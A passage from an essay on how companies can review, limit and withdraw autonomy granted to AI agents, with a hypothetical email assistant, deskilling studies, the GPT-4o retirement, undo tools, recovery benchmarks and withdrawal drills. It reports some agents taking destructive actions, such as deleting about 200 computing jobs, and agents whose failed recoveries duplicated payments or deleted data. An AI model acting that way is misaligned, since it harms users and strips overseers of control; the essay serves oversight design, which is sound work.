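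Deadlines also attract lobbying because everyone knows when the decision will come. Section 702's supporters have an incentive to act before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Jim Himes, a senior Democrat on intelligence matters who supports the power, said the next Congress would pass a very different version. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), the campaign group Demand Progress announced that it and 26 other organisations had written a letter opposing that plan. They expect to have more influence over the law next year.

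A product team could do something similar by bundling the renewal of supplier payments with a popular redesign, or by asking for it while the head of risk is on leave. As with resets of the baseline, the company should decide on renewals separately from launches. It can also set the decision date when it makes the grant and name a deputy for the head of risk.

Another problem is that a shared expiry date ties unrelated permissions together. When Section 702 expired, the rest of its part of the surveillance law expired too, including sections on other matters. If all of the email assistant's permissions ended on the same day and were renewed by a single vote, a dispute about payments could also stop it from archiving newsletters, and managers might renew everything to avoid that. With separate votes, they could end its permission to make payments and still let it archive newsletters.

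## Why autonomy is hard to take back

A review or an expiry date can end a grant of autonomy, and the email company can then switch the feature off in a minute, but its customers may need much longer to adjust. Technical reversibility is whether the software can return to its earlier state, while practical reversibility is whether the people and organisations using the product could work without the withdrawn grant.

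The company could measure practical reversibility by how long customers would take to get back to doing the task themselves as well as they did before the launch. Most people could go back to archiving their own newsletters the same day. A firm that let its bookkeeper go because the assistant pays the invoices might need three months to hire another. The same grant can also be much harder for some customers to give up than for others.

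Autonomy gets harder to withdraw for four main reasons. People lose a skill or never learn it, organisations rearrange work around the assistant, users come to regard the grant as theirs, and managers fear losing customers to a rival that keeps the feature.

### Skills that fade or never form

People usually get worse at tasks they stop doing. Someone who has paid invoices by hand for years may notice at once that a supplier's bank details have changed. After a year of automatic payments, that person may no longer check for such changes, and a colleague who joined after the launch has never had to.

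The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One purpose is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that began using AI to detect adenomas. Nineteen experienced doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

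The study compared two periods, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. The later patients included more men, but that should have raised the detection rate, because doctors in the study found adenomas more often in men. Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Zhou notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how many adenomas they find. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired.

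Osmani also questions whether doctors with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The difference matters to a company withdrawing autonomy from an AI, because people may recover an old habit in days but need months to relearn a skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested withdrawal more directly in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth, not always an adenoma) of at least 5 mm.

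| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, the gain didn't last. The margin of error is wide enough that the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen to about 23%, so the study could have missed a modest loss.

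Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in Poland may have been temporary, because the doctors there were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), casts some doubt on that explanation. It followed doctors at one centre for three years while half of the rooms had AI, and unaided detection did not decline. But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

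The medical evidence for skill loss is weak, but it may also understate the risk of skill loss from AI agents. The colonoscopy systems marked suspicious spots while a doctor did the examination, so the doctors kept using their skills. An AI agent that pays invoices takes over the whole task, so its users get no practice.

Withdrawing an AI system can do harm even if nobody has lost any skill, because people also lose its help. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at US veterans' facilities that adopted AI and fell slightly at the others. A hospital that removed the system would probably miss more adenomas, even if its doctors had kept their skills.

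### Work rearranged around the assistant

When an assistant takes over a task, managers hire fewer people for it, accept more work and drop procedures that no longer seem necessary. Withdrawing the assistant's autonomy does not reverse any of these changes.

Suppose a customer of the email company receives 3,000 supplier invoices a month, and a clerk needs five minutes to pay each one. That is 250 hours of work a month, so the customer needs two clerks, who each have about 150 hours. With automatic payment, the customer keeps only one clerk, for unusual cases. If the email company then withdraws the grant of autonomy completely, that clerk can pay 1,800 invoices a month, and 1,200 go unpaid. If hiring a second clerk takes three months, the backlog reaches 3,600 invoices.

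The workload is much smaller if the assistant still prepares each payment and the clerk only approves it. At one minute each, 3,000 approvals take 50 hours, which one clerk can manage. But the clerk may not check them properly, because people often approve AI agents' requests without reading them.

There is less direct evidence on staffing than on skill, but Google's plans suggest how large the effect could become. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want to hold the cost of running Google's systems steady while AI helps developers work up to four times as fast. If they succeed, Google will have many more changes to look after without a matching increase in engineers. Taking autonomy away from its repair agents would then leave the engineers with more incidents than they could handle.

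Tools that only advise people can have a similar effect. Google reports that its AI-generated dashboards cut the average time to bring an incident under control by about 44% where they are available. If the engineers lost the dashboards, the same incidents would take almost 80% longer (1 ÷ 0.56 is about 1.79). A team that had planned its night shifts around the shorter time would then have too few people.

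In the Polish centres, too, the workload changed along with the technology. Allan Tucker, another professor quoted by the Science Media Centre, mentions major changes to the endoscopy department in the middle of the study. These changes make it harder to tell whether the doctors lost skill. They also make it harder for a manager to withdraw a system, because the old way of working has gone even if the old skills remain.

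### Users who regard the grant as theirs

People often object more to losing something than to never having had it. The clearest example in AI is the reaction when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Withdrawing a model differs from withdrawing autonomy, since many people missed GPT-4o's personality and hardly anyone would feel that attachment to automatic payments. But the case still shows how users respond when a company takes away something they have built habits around.

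GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. After protests under the hashtag #keep4o, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One user who relied on it in a creative business called its removal without notice a huge blow.

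Lai also examined how people described the loss of choice. Among posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% demanded rights or a say in decisions, compared with about 15% of the others. Only 31 posts used such words, and all 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, so the result is only suggestive and describes a vocal group. It fits the idea that people resist a withdrawal more when they have no say in it.

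OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026, with two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that some paying users had needed more time to move their work to another model, that newer models now had more of the warmth those users wanted, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In a product with 500 million users, 0.1% would be half a million people.

The protest was larger the second time. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, the independent researcher Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 and found that activity peaked around the final retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with it, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users also protested before the deadline,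 partly over the replacement's colder personality.

These posts come from people who had joined a campaign, so they can't show how most users felt. But they suggest that waiting for usage to fall won't necessarily reduce protest against a withdrawal, because the remaining users may be those who care most, and they have had months to organise. OpenAI still went through with the retirement, but the protest delayed it by six months and influenced the models that followed.

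The email company should expect less grief and more complaints about work and choice. Someone who has paid for an assistant that handles bills may feel entitled to that feature, whatever the terms of service allow. Announcing a clear end date at launch might reduce this feeling, but users will probably stop believing the date if the company renews the grant every year.

### The competitive argument against withdrawal

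Managers who accept that a grant is too risky may still refuse to withdraw it because of competitors. Their argument has four premises:

1. Many users value the grant enough to care when it disappears.
2. A rival offers the same thing and will continue to do so.
3. Those users can switch to the rival easily, and a good number will.
4. Losing them would cost the company more than it would gain by withdrawing the grant.

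If all four are true, withdrawal hurts the company and protects few people, since the users who leave face a similar risk elsewhere.

For a popular feature, the fourth premise holds even if few users would leave. Suppose 100,000 people use automatic payments to new suppliers, each pays the email company $120 a year, and the grant adds $28,500 a year in expected losses. Even if the company reimburses every loss, withdrawing the grant costs more in revenue than it saves if 238 users, about one in 420, leave.

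The first premise fails when few people use the feature. If only 1,000 people use those payments, 238 is almost a quarter of them, and that large a share is unlikely to leave over one permission. Managers should check how many people rely on the permission before they assume withdrawing it would be expensive.

Users may also find it hard to switch, because an assistant that knows their suppliers, contacts and preferences is difficult to replace. They may stay even if they are angry. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o, and Lai also found few stories of people moving elsewhere. But a campaign to bring back a model attracts people who want to stay, and those who left quietly would be missing from both samples. When switching is hard, withdrawing a feature is safer for the company but worse for its customers, who can't easily get the feature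 elsewhere.

The second premise depends on what rivals do. They might withdraw the same feature after an accident of their own, or a rule might require every company to restrict it.

A public incident can also overturn the fourth premise. If a fraud cost users $5 million in a year and the company had to repay them, withdrawing the feature would be more expensive only if it drove away almost 42,000 customers. Some customers might also leave because the company had kept the feature. But before an incident, managers can see the revenue at stake and can only estimate the harm. The argument for keeping the feature is therefore most persuasive when withdrawal could still prevent the damage.

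### Features that companies did withdraw or narrow

Companies sometimes take AI features back. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy products without leaving ChatGPT. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) explains that buyers confirmed the shipping details and paid the merchant, so the AI was not spending money on its own. In March 2026, OpenAI scaled the feature back and moved purchases to retailers' own apps and websites.

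An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by The Keyword said the change would "better meet merchants and users where they are". Low adoption probably mattered more. Shopify's president said only about a dozen merchants on its platform were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Shopify told the consultancy Forrester that the number was closer to 30, which Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* still called "a drop in the bucket". The feature was only about five months old, so none of the four causes had had much time to develop. Few businesses had arranged their work around it, and shoppers could still buy the same products another way.

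Amazon narrowed the autonomy of AI in its software development in response to harm. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes several serious outages of Amazon's shopping website in one week, including one that blocked checkout and account access for six hours. Internal documents mentioned a trend of incidents linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. But it added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes.

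Amazon kept the AI tools and restored a human check, which disrupts work less than withdrawing the tools completely. It could also do this without asking customers to give anything up, and it still had senior engineers who could review code. A company that had stopped training such engineers would have found this much harder.

A survey by Sinch, which sells customer communication services, suggests that reversals are common. CX Dive reports that about three quarters of the large enterprises surveyed had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing AI agent. Nearly a third named exposure of customer data as the leading cause, 22% named invented answers or risk to the brand, and 16% couldn't work out what had gone wrong. The rate of rollbacks and shutdowns was higher, at 81%, among organisations with mature governance, perhaps because they notice more problems or find it easier to act on them.

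These answers suggest that companies can sometimes take autonomy back. But a rollback can mean anything from closing a service to restoring last week's version. Withdrawing an agent after a month is also much easier than withdrawing one that customers have relied on for two years.

### Google's case against preserving manual skills

Papapanagiotou and colleagues oppose making Google's reliability engineers keep practising to prevent skill loss, calling it "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual skills that don't scale. As AI takes over routine repairs, they want engineers to design the limits within which agents work, check the data used to test the agents and oversee their decisions.

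There is a good argument for letting manual skills lapse. Time spent practising a repair that agents do thousands of times could go towards making the agents safer. Manual skill is also a poor backup if there are too few people to do the work by hand.

Suppose Google's repair agents normally resolve 800 of 1,000 daily incidents, and there are enough engineers for the other 200. If an outage disabled the agents for three days, the engineers would face five times their usual work. Even perfect manual skills would not close that gap, so Google is right that making everyone practise everything would be a weak defence.

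But the engineers would still have to decide which services to restore first and then restore them by hand, including the systems that the agents need. Google's design also depends on people being able to take over, because AI Operator passes an incident to an engineer, with a record of its investigation, when it can't find the cause or the problem is outside its limits. Google calls the emergency control that revokes the agents' autonomy a "Red Button". If engineers pressed it, they would face the hardest incidents with less recent practice on ordinary ones. They might hesitate to press it if they doubted that they could manage without the agents.

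A sensible compromise is to identify the few manual procedures that people would need in a long outage, practise those regularly, and let the rest fade. This is compatible with much of Google's argument, because Google objects to skills that don't scale, and a small team can restore a handful of critical services without growing.

Withdrawing a single grant of autonomy requires different skills from engineers. If Google decided that agents could no longer move traffic between groups of servers without approval, the agents would still investigate the fault and prepare the change, and engineers would only have to approve it. They would need little skill at typing the commands but enough judgement to recognise a bad proposal. Google's plan to train engineers as overseers suits this case well if people can learn such judgement without having done the repairs themselves, which nobody has yet shown.

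Recognising a false invoice is the skill that the email assistant's users should keep. The company could ask them to decide on a small random share of payments before they see what the assistant would do. Users would get some practice, and the company would learn how many could still take over.

### How resistance grows and when to hold the first review

Each of the four causes takes time to develop. If a customer replaces 20% of its accounts staff every year, after one year a fifth of them have never paid an invoice without the assistant. After three years, almost half have not (1 − 0.8³ is about 49%). Meanwhile the firm may have cut staff, and rivals may have copied the feature. If the share of the email company's million users with automatic payments switched on grows from 5% to 40%, withdrawing the feature affects 400,000 people instead of 50,000.

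Resistance doesn't grow at a steady rate, and it can fall if a good replacement appears, as OpenAI hoped with GPT-4o. Still, when the first review comes late, managers will often find a grant that they would not make today but feel unable to withdraw. The email company in the earlier example held its first full review after the twelfth launch, when its oldest grants had been in force for at least fifteen months.

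Less evidence is available at an early review. At 1,000 payments a day, three months without serious harm would only suggest that fewer than one payment in 30,000 causes it, which may not be good enough for large payments. Waiting a year would provide four times as much evidence, but by then many customers would have reorganised their work.

The company could hold its first full review after six months, when only four grants are in force. Any grant that lets the assistant spend money could have its own review within three months of launch. No study establishes these exact dates, but they are meant to let managers decide before most customers have given up their old way of working. If managers still can't judge a rare harm by then, they can delay offering the feature to more people, which is much easier than taking it away later.

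## Designing launches that can be undone

An early review is useful only if managers can still act on it, which depends partly on choices the team made before the launch. Calling a launch reversible may mean that someone can undo what the assistant did, that the company can switch the grant off, or that users can go back to working as they did before. A launch can be reversible in one of these ways but not the others.

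### Undoing an action, a grant and a way of working

Suppose the email assistant sends a customer's confidential price list to a rival firm. Nobody can undo that action, because the rival has read the message and will remember the prices even if it deletes the file. The company can withdraw the grant within a minute, which stops the assistant from replying to outside contacts and returns it to writing drafts. Returning customers to their earlier way of working is possible but harder. A firm that gets 200 routine enquiries a day now needs someone to check and send 200 drafts, and the person who used to do this may have been given other work.

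*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats reversibility as a property of each task an agent takes on. It calls for stricter controls on sending an external email or deleting a database than on drafting an email or flagging a database entry. This helps a company judge single actions, but not whether it could withdraw a whole grant of autonomy. Testing only the off switch doesn't show that either, because the test doesn't cover messages already sent or whether customers have the staff to work without the agent.

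### Tools for reversal

Before the email company lets its assistant pay suppliers, it can do a dry run, in which the assistant lists the payments it would make but moves no money. The team compares the list with what users paid. Google requires its agents' tools to support dry runs. A dry run can show who would receive an email or a payment, but not what the recipient would do next.

The company can then use a staged rollout, giving the feature to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and stopping if problems appear. If it stops at the first stage, at most 10,000 of its million users have to change back. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the usual waiting periods between stages to become a bottleneck as AI writes more code, and want automated checks to decide faster when a release can move to the next stage. Faster decisions suit faults that appear at once, such as a crash, but work poorly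 for false invoices, which users may take weeks to notice.

A feature flag is a setting that lets a company turn a feature on or off without installing a new version of the software. With one, the company can end a grant in a minute and leave everything else running. The company also has to decide who may use the flag. In an example from Malhotra, an agent may turn a new feature on and off for test systems and the company's own staff, but releasing it to customers requires a key that the agent doesn't hold.

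Saved states help undo single actions. The software copies a file or record before the agent changes it, and restores the copy if the change was a mistake. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration: the copy is complete, the agent or its user can put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version. A backup of the price list fails the last condition because outsiders have already seen or acted on the changed prices.

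When the original state can't be restored, a compensating action may come close, such as cancelling a hotel room for a fee. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that plan for this. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of what its agents have done so that a separate "Undo Agent" can reverse it.

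Companies should keep copies of the agent as well as of its data. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) reports that restoring an agent's saved instructions brought back its original behaviour. When an AI had to write the reversal without seeing the old instructions, agreement with the original behaviour was about 0.16 lower on the study's measure. The study also shows why companies should compare results task by task. After four changes to the agent, 20 tasks went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, so the average hardly moved even though about one task in six had a different outcome.

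Delayed execution gives people time to stop an action before it takes effect. *Atomix* (2026) uses the example of a trip with a refundable flight hold, a hotel room with a cancellation fee and a confirmation email that nobody can recall. The system holds back lasting effects until they are safe to release. *Cordon* (2026) lets an agent change local data, which it can roll back, but holds external effects until the whole set of actions passes its checks. Once it releases them, it can only compensate for them. If the email assistant waited ten minutes before sending each reply, users could cancel the message with the price list, provided they saw it in time.

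An emergency stop is for cases where nobody yet knows which action or grant of autonomy caused the problem. Google's "Red Button" lets engineers pause everything its agents are doing, block new actions, or revoke L3 autonomy (acting without approval in defined situations) across all systems. Agents that lose L3 autonomy can still investigate and propose repairs. None of the three options reverses what the agents have already done, and a pause can leave a job half finished.

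### The undo test

Before letting an agent do something alone, Malhotra suggests asking whether it can restore the earlier state by itself and how bad a mistake would be. If it can and the damage would be acceptable, the system records the action and lets it proceed. Otherwise someone else must approve the action, and the system records who did so and why. The agent that deleted about 200 computing jobs would have needed approval, because nobody can simply restore a colleague's running job.

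Archiving newsletters easily passes the test. Booking refundable travel passes until the refund deadline, so the assistant should tell its user about the booking before then. Paying a new supplier fails on both questions. Sending acknowledgements is harder to judge. The assistant can't unsend one, so a strict test would require approval every time, but a mistaken "thank you, we have received your message" rarely hurts anyone.

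Waghmare and Sufi divide actions more finely, into five classes. The examples here are from the email assistant.

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Look up a supplier's address | Act alone |
| Restorable | Archive a newsletter | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Book a room it can cancel for a known fee | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | Change who can open the user's mailbox | Ask every time |
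| Irreversible | Send a file to an outside contact | Never act alone |

This scheme is just as strict about acknowledgements, since it counts any message meant for outsiders as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility shouldn't replace a judgement of severity, and the email company needs to consider both. It could reasonably allow permanent mistakes that do almost no harm and forbid reversible ones that would do serious harm before anyone noticed.

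People can also disagree about which class an action belongs to. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the scheme's draft labels with an AI's help, 75 of the new ratings matched the drafts and 67 were higher. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change before someone reversed it. A team that wants approval for a launch has a reason to choose assumptions that make approval easier, so someone outside the team should assign the classes.

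### How well agents undo their mistakes

There is still little research on undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run and retain memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Recent experiments suggest that agents can't yet be trusted to undo the effects of their own actions.

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They took tasks an agent had completed, stopped partway, and had it make a wrong move. They then checked whether it returned to the earlier state by comparing screenshots and replaying the remaining steps to see if the task still succeeded. With up to two steps to recover, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 27% of the time and GPT-5.4 18%. With up to ten steps, the rates fell to 6% and 5%.

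Nobody had told the agents to restore the earlier state, and their stated reasoning suggests that they seldom tried. An explicit instruction to do so raised success by about 18 percentage points on average across the models and tests, though even then no agent recovered reliably. A product should therefore have a separate undo command instead of relying on the agent to notice its error and reverse it.

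Agents can also make things worse when they try to recover from a failure. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its actions had already taken effect, mostly in a simulated shopping app. They estimate that 24.6% of the recoveries did harm (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated something the agent had already done, and the others deleted data or made a wrong change, such as ordering the wrong product. Across the whole sample, including cases where the database didn't confirm the partial failure, agents left the damage in place in 49 of 51 harmful recoveries. Models from 2025 and 2026 did harm less often than older ones (14.6% against 29.5%), but one small model supplied most of the newer cases.

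Repeated actions are particularly dangerous with payments. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated a server that carries out a request but whose confirmation gets lost. Two small open-weight models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. In trials where they could do the task without this fault, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an effect in 53% of trials. For the email assistant, that could mean paying an invoice twice.

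A well-known remedy is to attach a unique number to each payment so that the bank ignores a second request with the same number. Sah and colleagues found that every recovery succeeded without duplicates in the three workflows where the server supported such numbers. But in a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, numbers chosen by the AI model didn't detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new number when it tried again. The email company's own software should therefore assign the numbers, though this still wouldn't stop the assistant from paying the wrong supplier the first time.

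### What the 0.8% figure means

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' tool calls were irreversible. Claude read each of the nearly one million sampled calls with its surrounding context and judged whether anyone could undo the action. Emailing a customer counted as irreversible. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the calls, but they checked Claude's judgements against internal data where they could. Claude had limited information about the systems behind the calls, so it could easily have missed a backup that would let someone undo a deletion.

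Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents make many small edits that version histories can undo. Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that take many steps. An assistant that mainly sends email would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

If the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible were spread evenly and independently, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible call (1 − 0.992^100). In practice they probably cluster in certain tasks, so many tasks would have none and a few would have several.

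The rare calls can also account for most of the harm. Suppose that in 1,000 actions, the expected loss is $2 for each of the eight irreversible ones and one cent for each of the others. The eight would cause $16 of the $26 in expected losses. A company could require approval for only those eight, which would protect users far better than asking them about everything. The figure also covers only single actions, so it doesn't measure how easily a company could withdraw a grant.

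### Why reversibility decays

A team that finds a fault an hour after a release can usually go back to the previous version. After a week, going back may do more damage than the fault, because it also removes every change made since the release, including bug fixes and security patches. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem" (a pull request is a proposed change to a program's code). If a team makes 20 changes a day and finds the fault after five days, a rollback removes about 100 other changes, or about 400 if AI helps the team work four times as fast.

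Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in a single text file. Restoring a saved copy worked in all four test files when nobody had edited them after the agent. When someone had edited them, restoring the copy erased that person's work every time. Another method compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit. It kept the later work if that was in a different paragraph. If both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict.

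Google's answer is to switch off the faulty part with a feature flag, or to have AI quickly write a repair that leaves the other changes in place. A flag works well for a grant of autonomy only if later features don't depend on that grant. In the third quarter, the email assistant gained permission to reply to outside contacts and to book meetings. If it books meetings by emailing the other party, withdrawing the first permission also breaks the second, along with any restaurant bookings made by email. Each new launch can rely on any earlier one, so the oldest grants tend to become the hardest to remove, even if they looked harmless at first.

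The company can slow this decay by requiring each team to list the earlier grants its feature needs and to specify what happens if one is missing. For example, the meeting feature could prepare an invitation for the user to send. Twelve grants have 4,096 combinations of on and off, which is far too many to test before every launch. But the company can easily run twelve tests, with a different grant switched off in each.

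Users grow more dependent on the assistant over the same period, and switching off the grant doesn't reverse that. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe a similar pattern in polluted lakes, where trout may return only years after the pollution stops, or never, because another species has taken their place.

### The value of keeping options open

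Economists have a way to value reversibility. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop land when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if preserved. The developer can always build later but can't restore the wilderness. Fisher and Hanemann explain that a planner who ignores the chance to learn more will undervalue preservation, even if the planner isn't averse to risk. The amount by which preservation is undervalued is called the quasi-option value.

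Suppose there is a 70% chance that automatic supplier payments are safe and bring a net benefit of $100,000 a year, and a 30% chance that scammers learn to exploit them, causing a net loss of $150,000 a year. The company will know which is true after one year. Without that knowledge, the expected value is $25,000 a year (0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $150,000).

| Choice | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
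| Launch now, with no way back | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Wait a year, then launch only if safe | $0 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Launch now, withdraw after a year if unsafe | $25,000 | $70,000 | $95,000 |

A manager who ignored what the company would learn by waiting would value waiting at only $25,000 and would launch at once. Counting that information adds $45,000, the quasi-option value, and makes waiting better than an irreversible launch. The ability to withdraw is also worth $45,000, the difference in value between launching immediately with and without it. The company should be willing to spend up to that much on flags, saved states and other means of withdrawal.

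The result depends on the cost of withdrawal. If going back to manual payments would cost customers $100,000, a 30% chance of withdrawal lowers the value of the reversible launch by $30,000, to $65,000. Waiting is then the better choice, even though the off switch works perfectly. But if the company waits, it has to learn about the danger without launching, perhaps from dry runs or a rival's experience, and either could miss a fraud aimed at its own product.

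### Whether easy reversal encourages risk

A company that believes it can undo anything may launch things it would otherwise reject. In the same calculation, an irreversible launch is worth making only if the payments have more than a 60% chance of being safe, but a 43% chance is enough if the company can withdraw for free after a year.

That can be reasonable, since some of the extra launches will turn out well and the others will end early. But users bear the losses in the meantime, and the company may be wrong to think it can withdraw a launch. A launch with a 45% chance of being safe has an expected value of $7,500 over two years if the company can withdraw it. If managers approve it on that basis but the company can't withdraw it, the expected value is a loss of $75,000.

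Reversibility could also weaken the review. Launch reviewers may stop objecting if they hear that the company can always switch the feature off, just as expiry dates won over some opponents of laws in the experiment by Underhill and Ayres. The company should count all the losses it expects to occur before a withdrawal, including irreversible harm, and keep the same ceiling on total losses for reversible launches. It should also ask for evidence that withdrawal works.

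### Withdrawal drills

The most direct evidence would come from withdrawing the grant for a day, much as Google causes controlled outages of its internal service Chubby. The email company could tell users that a drill will happen sometime in the next month, then switch off automatic supplier payments for a random 5% of them. The assistant would still prepare each payment, but users would have to approve it. The company would measure:

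- how long the assistant keeps paying after the switch, including payments it had already scheduled
- which other features stop working
- how many payments users complete on time, and how long each one takes them
- how many false invoices they approve
- how many users ask for help, and why
- whether everything works again when the grant returns

False invoices would be the hardest to measure. The assistant makes about 7,100 automatic payments a day, so 5% of users would account for only about 360, and a day might pass without a real fraud among them. With users' consent, the company could add test invoices that can't move money.

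A one-day drill also makes withdrawal look easier than it is. Suppose the company completely withdrew the assistant for one working day from the earlier customer, which has 3,000 invoices a month and only one clerk left. About 150 invoices would arrive, and the clerk could pay 90. A backlog of 60 looks manageable, but at that rate it would reach 3,600 after three months. The company should therefore check whether work is piling up as well as whether customers got through the day. A few volunteers could try a whole week, including the end of a month, when many bills are due.

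Because drills can also do harm, the company should leave out urgent payments such as wages, repay any late fees, and end the drill early if users can't cope. It should also set the pass mark beforehand. For instance, it could require that the last automatic payment happens within five minutes and that users handle 95% of invoices by their due date. If a feature fails, the company shouldn't extend it to more users until the team has fixed the problem and repeated the drill.

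## What a product company could run in practice

Withdrawal drills and full reviews take time from people who could be working on the next launch. The email company could adopt sensible rules and then never follow them because nobody has the time or authority to do so. The company needs testable conditions to find out whether a remedy is practical.

### Five conditions for a practical remedy

Someone at the company could check each of these within a few days:

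- **Someone owns the total.** If you ask five managers who is responsible for the assistant's total expected losses, they should all give the same name. That person shouldn't have a launch waiting for approval.
- **The data exist.** Pick ten things the assistant did yesterday without approval. Someone should be able to find the decision that allowed each one.
- **The review fits the release schedule.** The company launches new features every quarter, so a review that takes four months will describe an old version by the time it ends.
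- **The reviewer can stop a launch.** Look for the last launch that the reviewer delayed or changed. If there isn't one, the power may exist only on paper.
- **The decision survives a revenue target.** Look for a case in which managers kept a restriction even though it cost the company money.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) cites an index of 30 deployed AI agents, 25 of which had no published internal safety evaluations. The paper points out that companies may still test their agents without publishing the results.

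### Why nobody asks for a review

Product teams usually earn praise and promotion for launches. Allyn and Bond (2025) report in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told them that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritise privacy. According to Meta's *Privacy progress update*, privacy is a core component of engineering teams' performance evaluations. Both accounts can be true, so the test is which incentive prevails when fixing a privacy problem would delay a launch.

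No team is responsible for the risk that accumulates across launches. If every launch used its full allowance, the team behind the twelfth can defend the $28,500 a year in expected losses it added, but no team has to defend the total increase of $214,000 from all twelve launches.

A review that finds nothing also looks like a waste of money. Suppose a full review costs $20,000 and has a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cost $150,000. The expected saving is $30,000, so the review is worth doing. But there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that the first three reviews all find nothing, and a manager looking for savings would then see $60,000 spent and no faults found.

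New America's *Meta's Missteps*, which draws on leaked Facebook documents, describes a company that acted quickly after technical failures or bad press but did not reward people for anticipating problems. Leaked complaints may come from unusually critical employees, but managers anywhere can see an incident that happened more easily than one that a colleague prevented.

The email company can change some of these incentives. It could subtract a feature's measured losses from the revenue it credits to the team, and do so for two years instead of one quarter. It could also plant known faults, so that reviewers can show they find problems even when the real product is sound.

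### Reviewer hours for the email assistant

The table estimates the hours of work in the year after the twelfth launch, with all twelve grants in force and eight more launches planned. No study has measured how long these tasks take, so the hours are assumptions that a company should replace with its own. The estimates exclude ordinary launch reviews and the extra work that the new grants would create.

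| Remedy | Assumed work | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews | Two reviews, each with 20 hours to list the grants, 60 to run the old and new versions, 48 to test twelve combinations, 24 to study incidents, and 48 for decisions and records | 400 |
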